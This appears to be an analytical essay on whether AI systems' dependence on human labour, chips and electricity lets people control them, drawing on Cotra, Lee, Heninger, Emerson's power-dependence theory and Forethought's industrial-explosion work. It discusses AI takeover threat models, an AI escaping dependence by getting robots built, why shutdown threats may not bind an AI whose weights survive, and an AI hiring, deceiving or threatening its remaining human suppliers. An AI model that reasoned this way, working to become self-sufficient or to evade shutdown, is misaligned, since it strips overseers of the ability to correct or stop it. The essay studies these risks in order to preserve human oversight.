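Even if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, factories would need time to build them. In Denain and Rivière's calculations, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes about three million of these gears a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building more robots.

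Lee's point about durability greatly affects what those numbers mean. A steady output of five million robots a year gives 25 million working robots if each lasts five years, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasts a week. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs the work of tens of millions of people, so 25 million robots might be enough to replace them, but 100,000 would be far too few.

Others expect growth to become much faster once robots build robots. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages: people working under AI direction, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. It suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy would double its physical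 output about once a year. A forecaster interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months.

The yearly doubling is a more careful estimate than the others, but it describes an economy that is already automated. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the first working version will take to build, which the estimate doesn't cover. Lee's favourite example is a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, and he could not say exactly why.

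### Being needed without being in charge

An AI that decides not to risk destroying humanity could still ignore what people want. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on people for important physical tasks. One commenter on Heninger's post expected that a greedy AI's easiest route to independence would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

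Dependence also protects only the people an AI needs. If Cotra's guess is right, it would need about 1% of humanity, although those workers in turn need farmers, doctors and teachers. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that other AIs of similar ability would also make killing everyone harder, because their goals would suffer if people died. But that protection also ends when those AIs can manage without people.

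People have long lived under rulers who needed them. Medieval landlords depended on peasants for food and still gave them orders. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population, the surviving labourers were hard to replace and could demand higher wages, but they were still not in charge, and the Crown passed a law to hold wages down.

The sociologist Richard Emerson turned this kind of observation into a theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's dependence on another grows with how much it wants what the other controls, and shrinks if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson then defined power by dependence:

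power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Dependence usually runs both ways, so power depends on which side needs the other more. An AI needs people to supply its electricity, for example, while people may need the work it does. The weaker side can improve its position by wanting less, finding another supplier, making itself more valuable to the stronger side, or joining with others so that the stronger side can't get what it needs elsewhere. An AI could get robots built to replace its human suppliers, and it could make itself more valuable by being useful.

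In practice, people can use an AI's dependence to control it if five things are true:

- They can withdraw something the AI needs, soon enough to matter.
- Enough of them will refuse at the same time.
- They know when to refuse.
- Refusing costs them less than it costs the AI.
- The AI cannot replace them.

### Refusing together and in time

Withdrawing maintenance would disable an AI only slowly. If every repair technician went on strike for a month and chips failed at 9% a year, the AI would lose less than 1% of its chips. Refusing to make new chips would limit its growth but leave it with the chips it already had. In an emergency, people would need to cut the power or let chip licences expire, and both depend on arrangements that mostly don't exist yet.

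A refusal also has to be nearly complete to work when many people can do the job. If an AI needs 1,000 technicians and 100,000 are qualified, it can get by even if 99% of them refuse, and it may be able to attract the rest with very good pay. Refusal is more powerful when there are few suppliers. The most advanced chip-printing machines have long come from one Dutch company, ASML, which could cut off the supply on its own. But the AI would then need to persuade only that company or threaten only one government.

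Countries may find it even harder than workers to act together. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back from rapid automated growth. A country that stopped supporting an AI could fall behind one that didn't, and the AI might offer to move its business to the other country.

Knowing when to refuse may be the hardest part. Heninger expected people to notice an AI learning to run its own supply chain, and they would if it did so secretly in a hidden factory. But an AI is more likely to learn this in the open, because companies will pay for it. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes trials in 2026 of robots that restart machines and connect network cables. One worker feared that robots could take over as much as 80% of the work there. These trials are almost certainly not an AI's attempt to escape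 human control, and nobody would treat them as one, but they still reduce the number of people an AI would need.

Cotra expects a confusing period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. AIs could stop depending on humans during that period without any event that prompts people to act. She suggests watching for AIs that take steps towards self-sufficiency on their own initiative, which would be a better warning sign than automation in general.

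### When people need the AI more

Even a well-timed refusal to maintain an AI fails if people can't go without the AI for long. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can switch it off safely if enough radiologists work there. If the hospital has stopped hiring radiologists because the AI is cheaper, switching it off makes patients wait for diagnoses, and training replacements takes years. A firm whose AI writes and maintains its software may have no employees who understand the code. A government that processes benefits with AI would have to explain late payments to millions of people.

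The AI might lose much less from a shutdown than the people who rely on it. Switching it off does not destroy it as long as its weights are on a disk, and if it expects people to need it again within a week, it expects to lose only that week. Patients who depend on its services can't be stored until it is switched back on. People could make the threat more serious by deleting the weights, but they would then lose the AI's services permanently, so the AI might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

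Cutting a region's electricity is an especially poor threat for the same reason. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, landline phones would fail immediately or within hours, and mobile networks soon afterwards. Some government networks might work for a few days, but only for a minority of people. Officials who blacked out a region to stop an AI could lose the communications they need to organise the rest of the shutdown. Threatening to use a switch that affects only the AI's own building is far more believable.

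The people with the authority to withdraw support from an AI may also gain the most from it. *The Intelligence Curse* compares the future owners of advanced AI to the rulers of oil-rich states, who can neglect their citizens because their income doesn't come from taxing them. If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have a strong reason to keep the AI running, even if most citizens wanted it shut down.

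Armed forces are the extreme case. Cotra describes a later stage when every country relies entirely on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. A country that disconnected its forces at that stage would be defenceless against any rival that had not.

Hospitals and firms can reduce their dependence while it is still cheap by keeping enough trained staff for essential work, practising a day without AI, and signing a contract with a second supplier. In Emerson's terms, these steps would secure other sources of what they need. The second supplier helps less if its model runs in the same data centre, or if both models share the fault that made the first one dangerous. Spare staff also look like waste in years without an emergency, so a hospital under financial pressure is likely to cut them.

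### Keeping people hard to replace

An AI that needs people now can still work to end that need, and so can the company that owns it. Uber depended on its drivers while it spent years trying to develop self-driving cars, and its drivers kept working. Workers in a chip factory may likewise train the systems that will replace them, because they are paid to and no single worker could prevent it.

In the first of Forethought's three stages, people would still do the manual work but AI would direct it, so power could shift even before robots take over that work. *The industrial explosion* estimates that better-directed workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Cotra and Lee discussed a version in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or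 more before robots could do everything. The AI would need many people but not their expertise, so it could easily replace any one of them. Heninger's argument relies on skills that take years to pass on, so it would be much weaker if an AI could guide workers in this way.

A government could try to preserve human leverage by requiring trained people at a few essential steps, such as starting up a power station or approving a chip factory's output. If Lee is right, the rule would cost businesses little, since they would need people there anyway. If Cotra is right, it would become expensive within about ten years, just as it began to matter, and companies would push to repeal it.

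Cotra wants someone to map everything that keeps AI running, count how many people it needs, and track the number as it falls. She points out that needing a million people is very different from needing a thousand. A government that waited for the count to reach zero would act far too late, because once an AI needs only a few thousand people, it may be able to hire, deceive or threaten that many.
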